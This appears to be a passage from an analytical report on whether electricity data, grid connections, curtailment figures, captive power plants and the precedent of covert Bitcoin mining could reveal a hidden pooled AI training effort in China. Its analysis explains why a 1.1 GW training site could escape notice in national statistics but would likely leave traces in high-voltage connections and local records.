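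The Strategist puts utilisation at some western data centres as low as 20 to 30 percent. It compares this with the official target of 60 percent, which refers to the share of racks that contain equipment, so its own figure presumably measures the same thing rather than how busy the servers are. The difference matters for electricity use because an empty rack draws no power, but an idle server still draws a good deal. A data centre with a quarter of its racks filled may have about a quarter of its planned load, while one with full racks that are busy a quarter of the time will have considerably more.

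Overbuilding makes plans much weaker evidence of a pooled effort. If a county announces a 1 GW computing park, builds half of it and fills 30 percent of the racks, the park's load might be around 150 MW. If dozens of local governments announce such parks whether or not they have customers, one more announcement hardly changes the odds that a pooled effort exists. An analyst should wait for signs that are expensive to fake or abandon, such as chip deliveries or a measured rise in load.

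China can be short of AI chips even when utilisation is low. Dagong Credit describes temporary shortages alongside long-term idleness. The two can coexist because a company that needs thousands of linked AI chips can't use an empty hall of low-power racks in Guizhou.

Idle buildings could also help someone hide a training effort. A project that moved into a half-empty data centre might need no new land, substation or hub allocation, so a lack of new plans would be weak evidence that no such project existed. The project would probably still need new cooling and wiring, since most older halls can't supply or cool racks that draw more than 100 kW. An analyst could look for contracts for that work in tender notices.

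### What the national computing network would centralise

Several official texts make China's national computing network sound like a pooled effort. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reports that five central authorities issued a plan in December 2023 to speed up the network's construction. In an interview reposted by a local government, an official of the National Data Administration said the network would let operators schedule computing resources across the country through linked regional, provincial and city platforms. According to an essay on computing and electricity by Xiao Yao, the 2026 Government Work Report called for very large AI clusters and stronger national monitoring and scheduling of computing.

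The 2025 action plan for connecting computing resources calls for a "market-led" system that the government promotes. The system was to connect the public computing resources of leading companies by 2026 and most public computing nationwide by 2028. "Public" here appears to mean capacity that owners offer to outside customers. The plan for the network's nodes describes one national node with regional and industry nodes below it. The nodes' systems would register computing resources under a common set of identifiers, let users trade computing, assign tasks to data centres and monitor operations in real time.

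The network would centralise the catalogue, the marketplace, the monitoring and much of the scheduling. The documents don't transfer ownership of the chips to the state or require companies to give up their own projects. Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, told reporters in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

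Scheduling many customers' jobs also differs from running one large training job. A scheduler can send a film studio's rendering work to Ningxia and a bank's model to Guizhou without connecting the two. A pooled training run would need a huge block of compatible chips, reserved for months and working in step. An expert from a national data-standards group told China Daily (2026) that model training could "wait in line" while urgent applications such as remote surgery went first.

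Chongqing's plan shows how little "central scheduling" can involve. The municipal government's 2025 draft, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, set a target of 110,000 petaflops of AI computing under the hub's central scheduling by 2027. The final version, from June 2026, lowered the target to 100,000 petaflops, or about 101,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw around 220 MW with Huawei 910Cs. The city wants more than 10,000 companies to use this capacity. Some of it would come from Xinjiang, where companies would take part on market terms. A headline about Chongqing scheduling Xinjiang's chips would therefore be accurate, but it wouldn't describe a pooled training effort.

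The unpublished $295 billion draft plan comes closest to state control of the hardware, because state companies would run most of the new data centres. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, based on unnamed sources, also reports that most of the money would come from state borrowing over five years and that at least 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese. The total excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it isn't clear how their data centres would fit into the network. Bloomberg's sources warned that details could change. The government had not confirmed the plan by 9 June 2026, according to *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026).

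Even a commercial network would make pooling easier, because officials could see which chips were idle and data centres would already have a common way to accept outside jobs. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the network's purpose as pooling computing nationally and sending work to underused data centres. But in April 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, named incompatible chips in different regions and slow network links among the problems holding back shared AI computing. If China solves these problems, a pooled effort could use existing sites and might need no new power allocation.

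### Allocations that would point to pooling

Some patterns in power and land allocations would fit a pooled effort better than others, but each also has a commercial explanation.

| Pattern | Why it would fit a pooled effort | Commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation gets power at several hubs | A run across several sites needs capacity in all of them | Cloud and telecoms companies want sites near customers everywhere |
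| One site gets its approval and power ahead of others | Officials are treating it as a national priority | The 2024 plan promises fast reviews and secure power to nationally designated AI centres |
| A province moves energy quota from other users to one site | The state is willing to sacrifice other projects | Provinces are supposed to replace small, inefficient data centres with large ones |
| The grid connection is far larger than known tenants need | An undeclared user is coming | Grid companies build ahead of demand |
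| Several sites with different owners open on the same schedule | One project is coordinating them | Owners face the same policy deadlines and chip shipments |
| Data centres at several hubs withdraw capacity from sale at once | One project has taken it over | One large customer has leased it |

The first pattern is very common. China Telecom's cloud division says the company had already planned a national network of data centres in 2020, with sites that closely matched the hubs the government later chose. A state company with power at all eight hubs is therefore unremarkable. Similar allocations to a research laboratory with no customers would be more interesting, especially if the sites also had the same type of chip and new dedicated fibre links between them.

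Priority supply deserves a little more weight because it shows that central officials consider a site important. But the 2024 plan offers priority supply to a whole category of AI centres, each of which may rent its machines to hundreds of companies. The analyst would need to know who receives the computing time. Developers sometimes reveal this in contracts or investor reports, but power allocations list only the site or its owner.

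If several data centres withdrew capacity from the rental market at the same time, that would be the hardest pattern to explain as ordinary business, particularly if they belonged to rival companies and no buyer came forward. Total electricity load might hardly change, but the resulting shortage of chips could raise rental prices.

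## Whether spare generating capacity would remove the signs of strain

An analyst who can't see a site's meter or its plans might look for its effects on other electricity users. Where power is scarce, a large new user can push up prices, wait years for a connection or build its own power station. Roytburg (2025) reports in *AI experts return from China stunned* that in the United States, data centres had added at least $15 a month to a typical household's bill in Ohio, and some companies were building power plants because the local grid was too weak. China has so much generating capacity that a large training effort there might cause none of these signs.

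### The argument from abundance

David Fishman, a specialist in Chinese electricity, makes this case in the same article. He says that China's reserve margin, the generating capacity it has beyond its highest demand, has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, while regional grids in the United States typically have about 15 percent. Chinese planners therefore treat AI data centres as a way to "soak up oversupply". He adds that idle coal plants could fill the gap if AI grew faster than wind and solar power.

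In Zhao, Fan and Han (2026), *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, Gao Xing, a utilities analyst at China Securities, reaches a similar conclusion from growth rates. Chinese electricity consumption grows by about 5 percent a year, so grid companies are used to expanding. AI might add 50 to 100 TWh a year, or around 1 percent of the total. In the United States, demand had been flat for two decades before AI arrived, and utilities had invested too little.

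The latest figures suggest that China has spare generating capacity. It had 4.16 terawatts (TW), or 4,160 GW, of capacity at the end of October 2026, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). That is 2.7 times the year's highest load, which the National Energy Administration reported as 1.557 TW on 7 August.

The National Energy Administration also expects consumption to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, with about 100 TWh of that coming from computing. The 1.1 GW test case would use 9.6 TWh a year, equal to about six days of national growth.

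### Installed and firm capacity

Installed capacity is the combined maximum output of every power plant. Firm capacity is the part that grid operators can rely on at the hour of highest demand. The two differ greatly in China because so many of its new plants are wind and solar farms. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of installed capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22 percent of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

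WAM reports that from January to October 2026, the average Chinese power plant generated as much electricity as it would have in 2,406 hours at full output. Those ten months had 7,296 hours, so the average plant ran at about a third of its capacity. Much of the other two-thirds was never available, because solar panels need sunlight and wind turbines need wind.

China's installed capacity without wind and solar is 2.12 TW, 36 percent above the 2026 peak. Fishman's margin of 80 to 100 percent must therefore include wind and solar. American planners normally count only a fraction of a wind or solar farm's maximum output towards their margins, so his comparison with the American 15 percent exaggerates China's advantage.

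Even 36 percent is too high, because some plants are always under repair and hydroelectric stations can run short of water. The government's target is much lower. By 2030 it wants a "supply adequacy ratio" above 1.1, meaning that supply should exceed demand by more than 10 percent at the highest peak, according to *China's new energy storage capacity to reach 300 GW by 2030* (Tang, 2026). The government would have no reason to set this target if it already had a dependable margin of 80 percent.

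| Measure | Capacity | Margin over the 2026 peak | Number of 1.1 GW sites the margin could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All installed capacity, October 2026 | 4.16 TW | 167% | about 2,400 |
| The same without wind and solar | 2.12 TW | 36% | about 510 |
| The 2030 target, applied to the 2026 peak | 1.71 TW | 10% | about 140 |

So Fishman's number is misleading, but his conclusion holds for the country as a whole. A 10 percent margin would be about 156 GW, and one training site would barely affect it. Firm capacity, meaning coal, gas, hydro and similar plants that can support the grid when wind and solar can't, is also growing faster than peak demand. According to the National Energy Administration, China added about 400 GW of capacity in the year to June 2026, of which 110 GW was firm. The summer peak rose by about 50 GW. Global Times' *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic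 activity* (2026) cites Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, as saying that coal plants still have about 20 percent to spare.

Individual provinces have less spare capacity. In June 2026 the National Energy Administration expected tight supply in parts of eastern, central and southern China. A month later it warned about extreme heat without wind and evening demand peaks without solar power. In those conditions, another 1.1 GW of demand could strain a province where supply is already tight.

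An outside analyst would still have trouble detecting AI training from signs of strain, because grid operators have several ways to prevent a shortage. They can bring in power from elsewhere, and transfers between provinces and regions reached a record 278 GW on 14 July, according to Global Times. They can also pay or ask customers to use less. *China's power load hits record high, may top 1.6 billion kilowatts* (Mo and Li, 2026) puts the country's capacity for managing peaks at more than 90 GW. If a province did run short on a hot evening, air conditioning would be the obvious explanation.

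### Supplying a constant load overnight

A 1.1 GW training site needs 26.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh) every day, spread evenly over 24 hours. Solar panels can produce that much energy, but only during daylight.

China's solar panels generated 1,170 TWh in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China's Solar Power Generation Overtakes Wind for First Time* (2026). Figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) imply that capacity grew from about 0.89 to 1.20 TW that year, so average output was about 13 percent of capacity. At that rate, matching the site's yearly consumption would take roughly 8.6 GW of panels.

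If those panels could power the site for ten hours a day, the other 14 hours would need 15.4 GWh from storage. At the end of 2025, Chinese storage systems, mostly batteries, could run at full output for an average of 2.58 hours, according to Dagong Credit. The site would need about six 1.1 GW battery systems with that average duration to cover the 14 hours. Dagong also cites an estimate that a data centre supplied directly by renewable plants might use less than half of their output unless someone coordinated the two.

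The same problem affects the whole grid. On the day of the 2026 peak, wind and solar briefly met more than 40 percent of the national load around midday, according to ITHome's *我国风光累计装机容量突破 20 亿千瓦* (2026). The solar part was gone after sunset. Winter is even harder because the days are short and demand is now nearly as high as in summer. The record winter load, set on 21 January 2026, was 1.433 TW, according to the National Energy Administration.

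But a site on the public grid doesn't need its own batteries. It can run on coal, hydro, nuclear and wind power at night, when other customers use less and many coal plants have room to increase output. Three in the morning is one of the easiest times for a training run to get power, while the early evening is much harder.

The site's night-time demand is roughly the output of one large coal unit, but a new coal plant would be weak evidence of such a site because China is building so many. It had 206 GW of coal capacity under construction in January 2026, which could supply almost 190 such sites (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*). Provinces had approved these plants in large numbers over the previous five years, and the energy regulator has since told provinces with enough firm capacity to "strictly limit" further additions.

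### How much wind and solar energy went unused

Curtailment is wind or solar output that plants could have generated but the grid didn't take. It is the part of China's surplus that looks most like free energy for a data centre. If $G$ is the electricity actually generated and $u$ is the official utilisation rate, the unused energy is:

$$E_{\text{unused}} = G\left(\frac{1}{u}-1\right)$$

In 2025 wind farms generated 1,130 TWh at a utilisation rate of 94.3 percent, so about 68 TWh went unused. Solar plants generated 1,170 TWh at 94.8 percent, leaving another 64 TWh unused. The total of 132 TWh is equivalent to a constant 15 GW.

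Official rates count only curtailment for "system" reasons. Myllyvirta and Qin (2026) say in *What drove China's historic drop in power-sector emissions?* that these rates leave out some losses caused by market trading and the terms of grid connections. To estimate the full amount, the two analysts measured how wind and solar output in each province had responded to the weather from 2020 to 2023, and used this to predict output in 2025. They found that generation would have been about 13 percent higher without the losses, a difference of about 299 TWh, or a constant 34 GW. But their method could also count other problems as curtailment, such as faulty equipment or new plants that weren't yet fully working.

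A later, higher estimate from Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air put unused wind and solar energy at 360 TWh in the first half of 2026, 49 percent more than a year earlier, according to Howe and Varadhan (2026). This implies about 242 TWh for the first half of 2025. If the total for 2025 was 299 TWh, that leaves less than 60 TWh for the second half. The drop seems too large, even though curtailment tends to be worse early in the year, when winds are stronger and factories close for the Lunar New Year. The 299 TWh estimate may be too low, or the two estimates may define losses differently.

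The next table assumes, for illustration, that all the surplus comes in the same six hours every day.

| | Official rates | Myllyvirta and Qin |
|---|---|---|
| Unused energy in 2025 | 132 TWh | 299 TWh |
| Surplus power during the six hours | 60 GW | 137 GW |
| Constant load it could supply without storage | 0 | 0 |
| Constant load it could supply with perfect storage | 15 GW | 34 GW |
| Storage needed for that load | about 270 GWh | about 610 GWh |

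Without storage, surplus electricity alone could not run a training site around the clock, because there is no surplus for 18 hours of the day. The site could still get about a quarter of its electricity from the surplus and the rest from other plants.

With perfect storage, the surplus could supply between 14 and 31 sites of 1.1 GW. Real storage would supply fewer, because batteries lose some of the energy they store and are far too expensive to use for storing energy from windy winter weeks until calm summer weeks. Tang reports a national target of 300 GW of new storage by 2030, which would hold about 770 GWh at the 2025 average duration. Grid operators will want much of that for the evening peak.

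The surplus also has to be where data centres can use it. By volume, some of the largest losses were in Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Hebei, which all have data-centre clusters, but Xinjiang and Qinghai, which have no national hub, also lost a great deal. Myllyvirta blames inflexible management more than a lack of power lines. Coal plants sell fixed amounts of electricity under long contracts, and provinces arrange most of their trades a year ahead. A data centre could therefore run on coal while wind farms in the next province stand idle.

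In principle, a large site in a province with surplus power would leave a small trace by reducing curtailment, the wind and solar energy that goes to waste. A 1.1 GW site that ran entirely on surplus for six hours a day would absorb about 2.4 TWh a year. But Howe and Varadhan report that the National Energy Administration stopped publishing monthly provincial curtailment figures in March 2026. Curtailment was rising quickly and frightening investors, which is a more likely reason for the decision than secrecy about AI.

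### Why the wires are harder to hide

Plentiful generation doesn't help a site that lacks a connection, and a large site needs a high-voltage one because of the current involved. For power $P$ and voltage $V$ in an ordinary three-phase supply, ignoring small corrections, the current is:

$$I = \frac{P}{\sqrt{3}\,V}$$

At 10 kilovolts (kV), a common voltage for local distribution in China, 1.1 GW would need about 64,000 amperes, which is impractical. At 220 kV it would need about 2,900 amperes, which engineers can split between several circuits, and at 500 kV it would need about 1,300.

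In northern Hebei, connecting a computing project to a substation of 220 kV or above takes at least three to five years, State Grid's Wang Zesen told Yicai Global. A large computing centre takes only 8 to 24 months to build, according to Zhao and colleagues. At that pace, work on the connection for a site that reached 1.1 GW in November 2026 would have started by late 2023. An analyst who suspects a particular site can search records from the earlier years for land allocations, line routes and transformer tenders. The analyst can also look for the towers and substation in satellite images, since these would be hard to hide even if officials kept the documents secret.

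Some cities would need major construction for a site this large. Zhao and colleagues report that computing in Datong, an old coal city in Shanxi, used more than 6 TWh in 2025 and accounts for 26.2 percent of the local grid's load. If that share refers to average load, the city's average load is about 2.6 GW, and a 1.1 GW site would increase it by roughly two-fifths. Spare coal plants elsewhere couldn't supply the site until the lines and transformers into the city could carry the extra power.

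Engineers must also prepare for the site to disconnect suddenly. In July 2024 a voltage disturbance in northern Virginia made around 60 data centres switch to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of load within seconds and raised the grid's frequency. A 1.1 GW site could remove almost three-quarters as much load by itself, so a careful grid company would study the risk before connecting it, however much spare generation the company had.

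A project could avoid the wait by using an existing connection. The Machang substation at Gui'an, for example, will have far more capacity than the area's data centres use today. A site with a captive power plant might also need less from the public grid, and strong political support could shorten approvals. Wang was describing ordinary projects in one area, so his figure of three to five years may not apply to a national priority elsewhere.

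Connection records, like the hubs' plans, tend to overstate the load. According to Dagong Credit, data centres usually apply for enough power to run every rack at its peak, with two independent supplies. A new 1.1 GW connection is therefore an upper limit on what the site can draw from the grid.

| Possible sign of a 1.1 GW site | Does spare capacity remove it? |
|---|---|
| National shortage or higher prices everywhere | Yes. The site is 0.07 percent of peak load. |
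| New power stations | Mostly. Existing plants could supply the site, and China is building many others anyway. |
| Shortage in one province | Not always. The risk remains on hot or windless evenings, but transfers and demand management can hide it. |
| Higher local prices | Only at some hours. Afternoon prices in Shandong and Sichuan have fallen below zero, while evening supply can be tight. |
| Long wait for a connection | No, unless the site takes over an existing one. |
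| New lines and substations | No, with the same exception. |

A national power shortage is unlikely whether or not a pooled effort exists, so the lack of one is almost no evidence against such an effort. Searching for new high-voltage connections is much more useful, though commercial data centres need them too.

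## Whether heavy industry and self-supplied power would hide the load

A large, steady load could be an aluminium smelter rather than a data centre, since smelters draw power on the same scale, day and night. Some big factories also run their own power stations, so much of their electricity never crosses the public grid. A training site could therefore be mistaken for a factory, or get its power from such a station and not appear in most grid records.

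### Factories that never switch off

A smelter makes aluminium by passing a strong direct current through alumina dissolved in molten salt at about 950°C. The current also keeps the salt hot. If the power fails for more than a few hours, the salt starts to solidify and can wreck the equipment, so smelters run around the clock all year. For a smelter producing $Q$ tonnes a year with $e$ megawatt-hours per tonne, the average load in megawatts is:

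$$L = \frac{Q\,e}{8760}$$

Chinese smelters need about 13.5 MWh per tonne. One that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses 6.75 TWh, an average of 770 MW. The 1.1 GW test site would use as much electricity as a smelter making 714,000 tonnes.

China made slightly more than 45 million tonnes of aluminium in 2025, up 2.4 percent, according to AlCircle's *NBS*. At 13.5 MWh per tonne, production used about 608 TWh, or a constant 69 GW, enough for 63 of the test sites. The year's growth in output added about 1.6 GW. Plants that make polysilicon for solar panels, ferroalloys for steel or caustic soda also run continuously, so a constant load in hourly data could come from any of these plants or from an aluminium smelter.

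Factories are easier to tell apart from data centres on the ground. A smelter's cells stand in rows of very long halls. A smelter that used as much power as the test site would take in about 1.4 million tonnes of alumina and ship out 714,000 tonnes of metal a year, so a site that draws that much power with hardly any freight going in or out isn't a smelter.

Officials could still hide the site on paper by attributing its electricity to smelters. If they spread the site's 9.6 TWh over the whole country's output, the smelters' apparent electricity use per tonne would rise by only 0.2 MWh, or 1.6 percent, and nobody outside would notice. If they attributed it all to one province that makes 5 million tonnes, the figure would rise from 13.5 to 15.4 MWh, which would be very hard to explain.

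Outsiders rarely have good enough data to make this check. Major industrial users report their energy use per unit of product to the National Bureau of Statistics, but the law makes individual companies' returns confidential. Smelters also differ in efficiency. A national aluminium plan for 2025 to 2027 aims for more than 30 percent of smelting capacity to reach the top efficiency level by 2027, and requires the least efficient smelters to upgrade or close. An analyst who applies the national average to one province could easily be wrong by a few percent.

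A data centre could also replace a smelter. China caps its aluminium capacity at 45 million tonnes a year, so companies generally have to retire old smelters to build new ones. A retired 500,000-tonne smelter leaves behind a 770 MW grid connection. If a training site took over the connection, the area's total consumption might not change.

### Subtracting the known users

An analyst can try to find an undeclared load by estimating what every known user in a province consumes and subtracting it from the total. The remainder is the residual:

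$$R = T - \sum_i q_i e_i - S - H$$

$T$ is the province's total electricity consumption, $q_i$ is the output of industry $i$, and $e_i$ is that industry's electricity use per unit of output. $S$ is consumption by services, including known data centres, and $H$ is consumption by households and agriculture. The CIA's economists tried a version of this calculation for the Urals in the 1950s. It suits a province such as Inner Mongolia, where producing a few bulk materials uses much of the electricity, better than one whose factories make thousands of different goods.

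The example below starts from a total of 330 TWh, roughly what Inner Mongolia consumed in 2018, judging by the load figures in the model by Yi and colleagues. The other numbers are illustrative, except the 13.5 MWh for aluminium.

| User | Output, million tonnes | MWh per tonne | Consumption, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 5 | 13.5 | 67.5 |
| Ferroalloys | 8 | 6 | 48.0 |
| Calcium carbide | 10 | 3.3 | 33.0 |
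| Polysilicon | 0.3 | 60 | 18.0 |
| Other industry | | | 92.5 |
| Services, including known data centres | | | 39.0 |
| Households and agriculture | | | 22.0 |
| **All known users** | | | **320.0** |
| **Total consumption** | | | **330.0** |
| **Residual** | | | **10.0** |

A residual of 10 TWh over a year equals a constant load of 1.1 GW, the size the analyst was looking for, but small errors could also produce it. A 1 percent error in the total is 3.3 TWh, or about 0.4 GW. If every estimate for a known user were 3 percent too low, the errors would add up to 9.6 TWh, almost the whole residual.

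Errors that don't all point the same way partly cancel. If each row has an independent error of typical size $s$, as a fraction of its consumption $x_i$, the typical error in the residual is:

$$\sigma_R = s\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

With $s$ at 5 percent, this gives a typical error of 6.9 TWh, or about 0.8 GW. A residual of 1.1 GW would be only about one and a half times that, far too little to support an accusation.

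The row for services is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues put the electricity used by computing nationally in 2025 at 196 TWh, while the National Energy Administration puts it at 170 TWh. The difference is equivalent to a constant load of 3 GW, nearly that of three test sites, and most likely arises because the two sources define a data centre differently.

Repeating the calculation every year helps because a consistent error affects each year's residual about equally. If the analyst always underestimates the electricity used to make ferroalloys by 5 percent, a jump in the residual from 10 to 20 TWh would still be some evidence of a new load. But factories change their equipment and products, and a resulting change in efficiency could look like a new load.

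The next table compares the 1.1 GW site with a 1 percent error in areas of different sizes. Huanqiu reports that Guangdong, part of the Greater Bay Area hub, used 283.8 TWh from January to April 2026.

| Area and period | Average load | 1 percent error | 1.1 GW as a share of the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 1,180 GW | 12 GW | 0.09% |
| Guangdong, January–April 2026 | 99 GW | 1.0 GW | 1.1% |
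| Inner Mongolia, 2018 | about 38 GW | 0.4 GW | 3% |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 24 GW | 0.2 GW | 5% |
| Datong, 2025 | about 2.6 GW | 0.03 GW | 42% |

In Guangdong, a 1 percent error in electricity consumption is almost as large as the site's load. The province's consumption also grew by 8.8 percent in a year, which added about 7.9 GW, so the method would not work there. Inner Mongolia is a better place to try it, although its consumption has grown since 2018 and the site's share would now be smaller.

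### The same calculation for one city

Subtraction works much better in a place the size of Datong, the coal city in Shanxi. Computing used 6 TWh there in 2025, which was 26.2 percent of the local load. If it was also 26.2 percent of the city's total consumption, everyone else used about 17 TWh. A 5 percent error in that estimate would be an average of about 0.1 GW, less than a tenth of the test site's load.

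Ordinary growth wouldn't hide the site either. Zhao and colleagues report that computing's electricity consumption in Datong rose by roughly 40 percent in 2025 and overtook that of the coal industry. The increase was only about 0.2 GW, and a 1.1 GW site would have added more than five times as much.

Local figures sometimes report data-centre consumption directly, which makes subtraction unnecessary. According to Huanqiu, data centres in Shenzhen used 273 GWh in the first 27 days of May 2026, or about 420 MW on average. The city's total rose by 20 percent over the year, but data-centre consumption in Guangming district rose by 85 percent, so the city figure alone would not show an analyst where to look.

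In a small area, one new factory can raise total electricity load as much as a training site would. A 500,000-tonne smelter would raise Datong's load by about 30 percent. An analyst therefore needs a list of new factories as well as consumption data, though a smelter of that size would be hard to miss.

### Power stations that belong to the user

A captive power plant is one that an industrial user owns mainly to supply itself. Chinese aluminium companies have built some very large ones. Shenhuo, an aluminium producer, has three 350 MW coal units in Xinjiang, according to China Power's company newsletter. Their combined 1,050 MW is very close to what the test site needs. In December 2025 the two companies connected an 800 MW wind farm, which is meant to replace 30 percent of the coal units' load.

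A smelter that closed or cut production could pass the output of its own power plant to a data centre next door. Coal deliveries and smoke from the plant would continue, and the public grid might carry no extra power. The meter where the site joins the grid records only the difference between what the site uses and what it generates. If the site used 1.1 GW and its plant produced 1 GW, the meter would show 0.1 GW.

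The National Energy Administration's consumption total is meant to cover all users, so it should include electricity that companies generate and use themselves. The administration's statistics on power stations' operating hours cover generating units of 6 MW and above, according to Mysteel's summary of the 2025 figures. A gigawatt plant could fall below that threshold only if it consisted of more than 180 small generators.

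Comparing a province's electricity supply with its consumption provides another check. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, for example, reports that the city generated 109.1 TWh in 2025 and brought in the rest of what it consumed. If a province counts a captive plant's generation but omits the data centre that uses it, supply and consumption will no longer match. Someone hiding the site would have to remove the electricity from both figures.

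Reporting all of the electricity as smelting, the owner's main business, would be simpler, but the residual method could then show that the province used far too much electricity for the metal it made.

### Direct lines from wind and solar farms

A company can also buy power from a wind or solar farm through a private line. In May 2025 the National Energy Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission issued national rules for such lines, which then served one customer each. Tang (2026) explains in *Green Power Goes Direct to Multiple Users* that the agencies extended the scheme to projects with several customers in May 2026. Huanqiu reports that the new policy gives computing facilities priority. In June 2026 the government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 also backed direct supply to data centres, according to Che and Baptista.

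Inner Mongolia published its own trial rules for projects with several customers in September 2026. The rules favour computing facilities and green hydrogen. Most types of customer can join only with a new load, but computing projects in the Horinger cluster, near Hohhot, can join even if they are already running.

These projects are either grid-connected or off-grid. The members of a grid-connected project share one connection to the public grid. An off-grid project has no electrical link to the public grid and must be able to run entirely on its own.

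In a grid-connected project, the wind and solar farms must cover at least 30 percent of the members' yearly consumption, and GMT8 Press' *Two departments* reports that the national minimum rises to 35 percent by 2030. For the test site, 30 percent is 2.9 TWh a year, so an average of 0.33 GW would bypass the public grid and the other 0.77 GW could still come from it. Without batteries, the site would need the full 1.1 GW from the grid on a calm night, so its connection would have to be almost as large as an ordinary one.

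An off-grid site would avoid the public grid, but the gigawatts of solar panels and batteries it needed would be easy to see in satellite images. Anyone who saw them could ask which customer used so much power in a place with no grid connection.

Direct supply might do more to hide who is using the power. Inner Mongolia's rules let smelters share a project with new customers, which could include a data centre. The project normally trades in the electricity market as a single participant, so other traders might see only the combined demand of, say, a 770 MW smelter and a 1.1 GW data centre. Because both loads are steady, the combined figure would not show how much power each was using.

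The grid company would know about the load, because the rules require it to meter every generator, customer and battery inside the project and to record when the electricity flows. The project can match each customer's consumption with wind and solar output hour by hour. Off-grid projects must pay the same government levies on electricity as grid-connected ones, which gives officials a reason to measure their consumption too.

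| How the site gets its power | What crosses the public grid | Who could measure the site's full load |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid supply | All of it | The grid company |
| Captive plant with a grid connection | Only the difference between use and generation | The owner, and officials who receive its reports |
| Direct line, grid-connected | Up to 70 percent over a year | The grid company, through meters inside the project |
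| Direct line, off-grid | None | The grid company, if it follows the metering rules |

Some of this information also appears in planning documents. Shanghai's application outline for direct-supply projects requires the location, the size of the load, a simple diagram of the internal network and the names of all companies involved. Inner Mongolia limits the connection voltage to 220 or 330 kV, depending on the local network, and requires a special safety assessment for projects that need to connect at that maximum. A gigawatt site would almost certainly need this assessment, so more officials would learn about the site.

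A national accounting rule should create another record. According to Bloomberg's *China's NDRC Sets Up Accounting Rules for Non-Fossil Power Use* (2026), the government wants to assign each kilowatt-hour of non-fossil electricity to a single user. If provinces apply the rule to direct lines, officials will know how much wind and solar power a training site used, though they are unlikely to publish the figure.

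### Bitcoin mining after the ban

China had a large electricity load from Bitcoin mining and was the world's largest mining country until its government banned the business in 2021, partly to save energy. Miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses, called hashes, competing to add the next entry to the currency's public ledger and collect a reward. The computers draw steady power while they run.

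*U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that China's crackdown had "effectively eliminated" Bitcoin mining there, citing data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Seven months later, the centre's next dataset showed that China was again a major mining country. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes this to a sudden increase in covert mining. China's share of world mining in January 2022 was 21.1 percent, according to Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world's No.2 Bitcoin miner*.

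Many miners had probably never stopped, and had hidden their location by routing their internet traffic through other countries. Miners are unlikely to have built a fifth of the world's capacity from nothing in a few months, in a country that had just banned mining.

Researchers measure mining in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses. An efficient machine uses few joules of energy per terahash (J/TH), which is a trillion guesses. An exahash is a million terahashes, so the conversion to power is simple:

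$$P\ (\text{MW}) = \text{hashrate (EH/s)} \times \text{energy per hash (J/TH)}$$

China's hashrate was about 120 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, or 12 percent of the world total, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Philpot works for Luxor, a mining services company that publishes these estimates every quarter. Modern machines use 14 to 17 J/TH, and older ones use 25 or more. The figures in the 2022 row are much rougher because they are based on an assumed world total of about 190 EH/s and on less efficient machines.

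| | China's share | Hashrate | Energy per hash | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s | 40–70 J/TH | 1.6–2.8 GW |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% | about 120 EH/s | 14–25 J/TH | 1.7–3.0 GW |

Figures for Russia support the 2026 estimate. The newspaper Kommersant reports that Russian mining has 2.3 to 2.7 GW of installed capacity and 13 to 17 percent of the world's hashrate. At the same ratio, China's 12 percent share would need 1.6 to 2.5 GW. Despite the ban, Chinese miners are probably drawing more power than the 1.1 GW test site, perhaps twice as much.

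Outsiders discovered this without using electricity data. According to Cryptonews' *China Is Third-Largest Contributor To Global Bitcoin Mining*, Luxor combines data from mining pools (groups of miners who share their rewards) with machine sales and the spread of its customers' software. Rising sales in China by Canaan, which makes mining machines, were further evidence.

None of these methods shows exactly where the miners are. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) notes that no public data break down Chinese mining by region, but people who trade the machines keep naming Xinjiang. In an article carried by LexisNexis, a miner there told reporters that much of the region's energy can't be sent elsewhere. TheEnergyMag also believes mining moved off the grid after the ban. If so, some of the mining load would be missing from the public grid's records, as would the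 load of a training site with its own power.

The authorities found some miners. Philpot links a 1.35-percentage-point fall in China's share of Bitcoin mining between January and April 2026, about 22 EH/s or 0.3 to 0.6 GW, to closures in Xinjiang in December 2025. The closures may not explain the fall, because the January figure should already have reflected most of them and low Bitcoin prices were forcing miners everywhere to turn off old machines. Philpot doesn't explain how officials found the sites. A grid company could find them by looking for customers whose load was far too large and steady for the business listed on their account.

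Cryptocurrency mining at 2 GW would use 17.5 TWh a year, less than 0.2 percent of China's electricity consumption. That is more than a fifth of what internet data services used in 2025, but miners have strong reasons to register under another category. Outsiders still can't locate this load after years of operation, so the lack of any visible sign of a training site in the consumption figures is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

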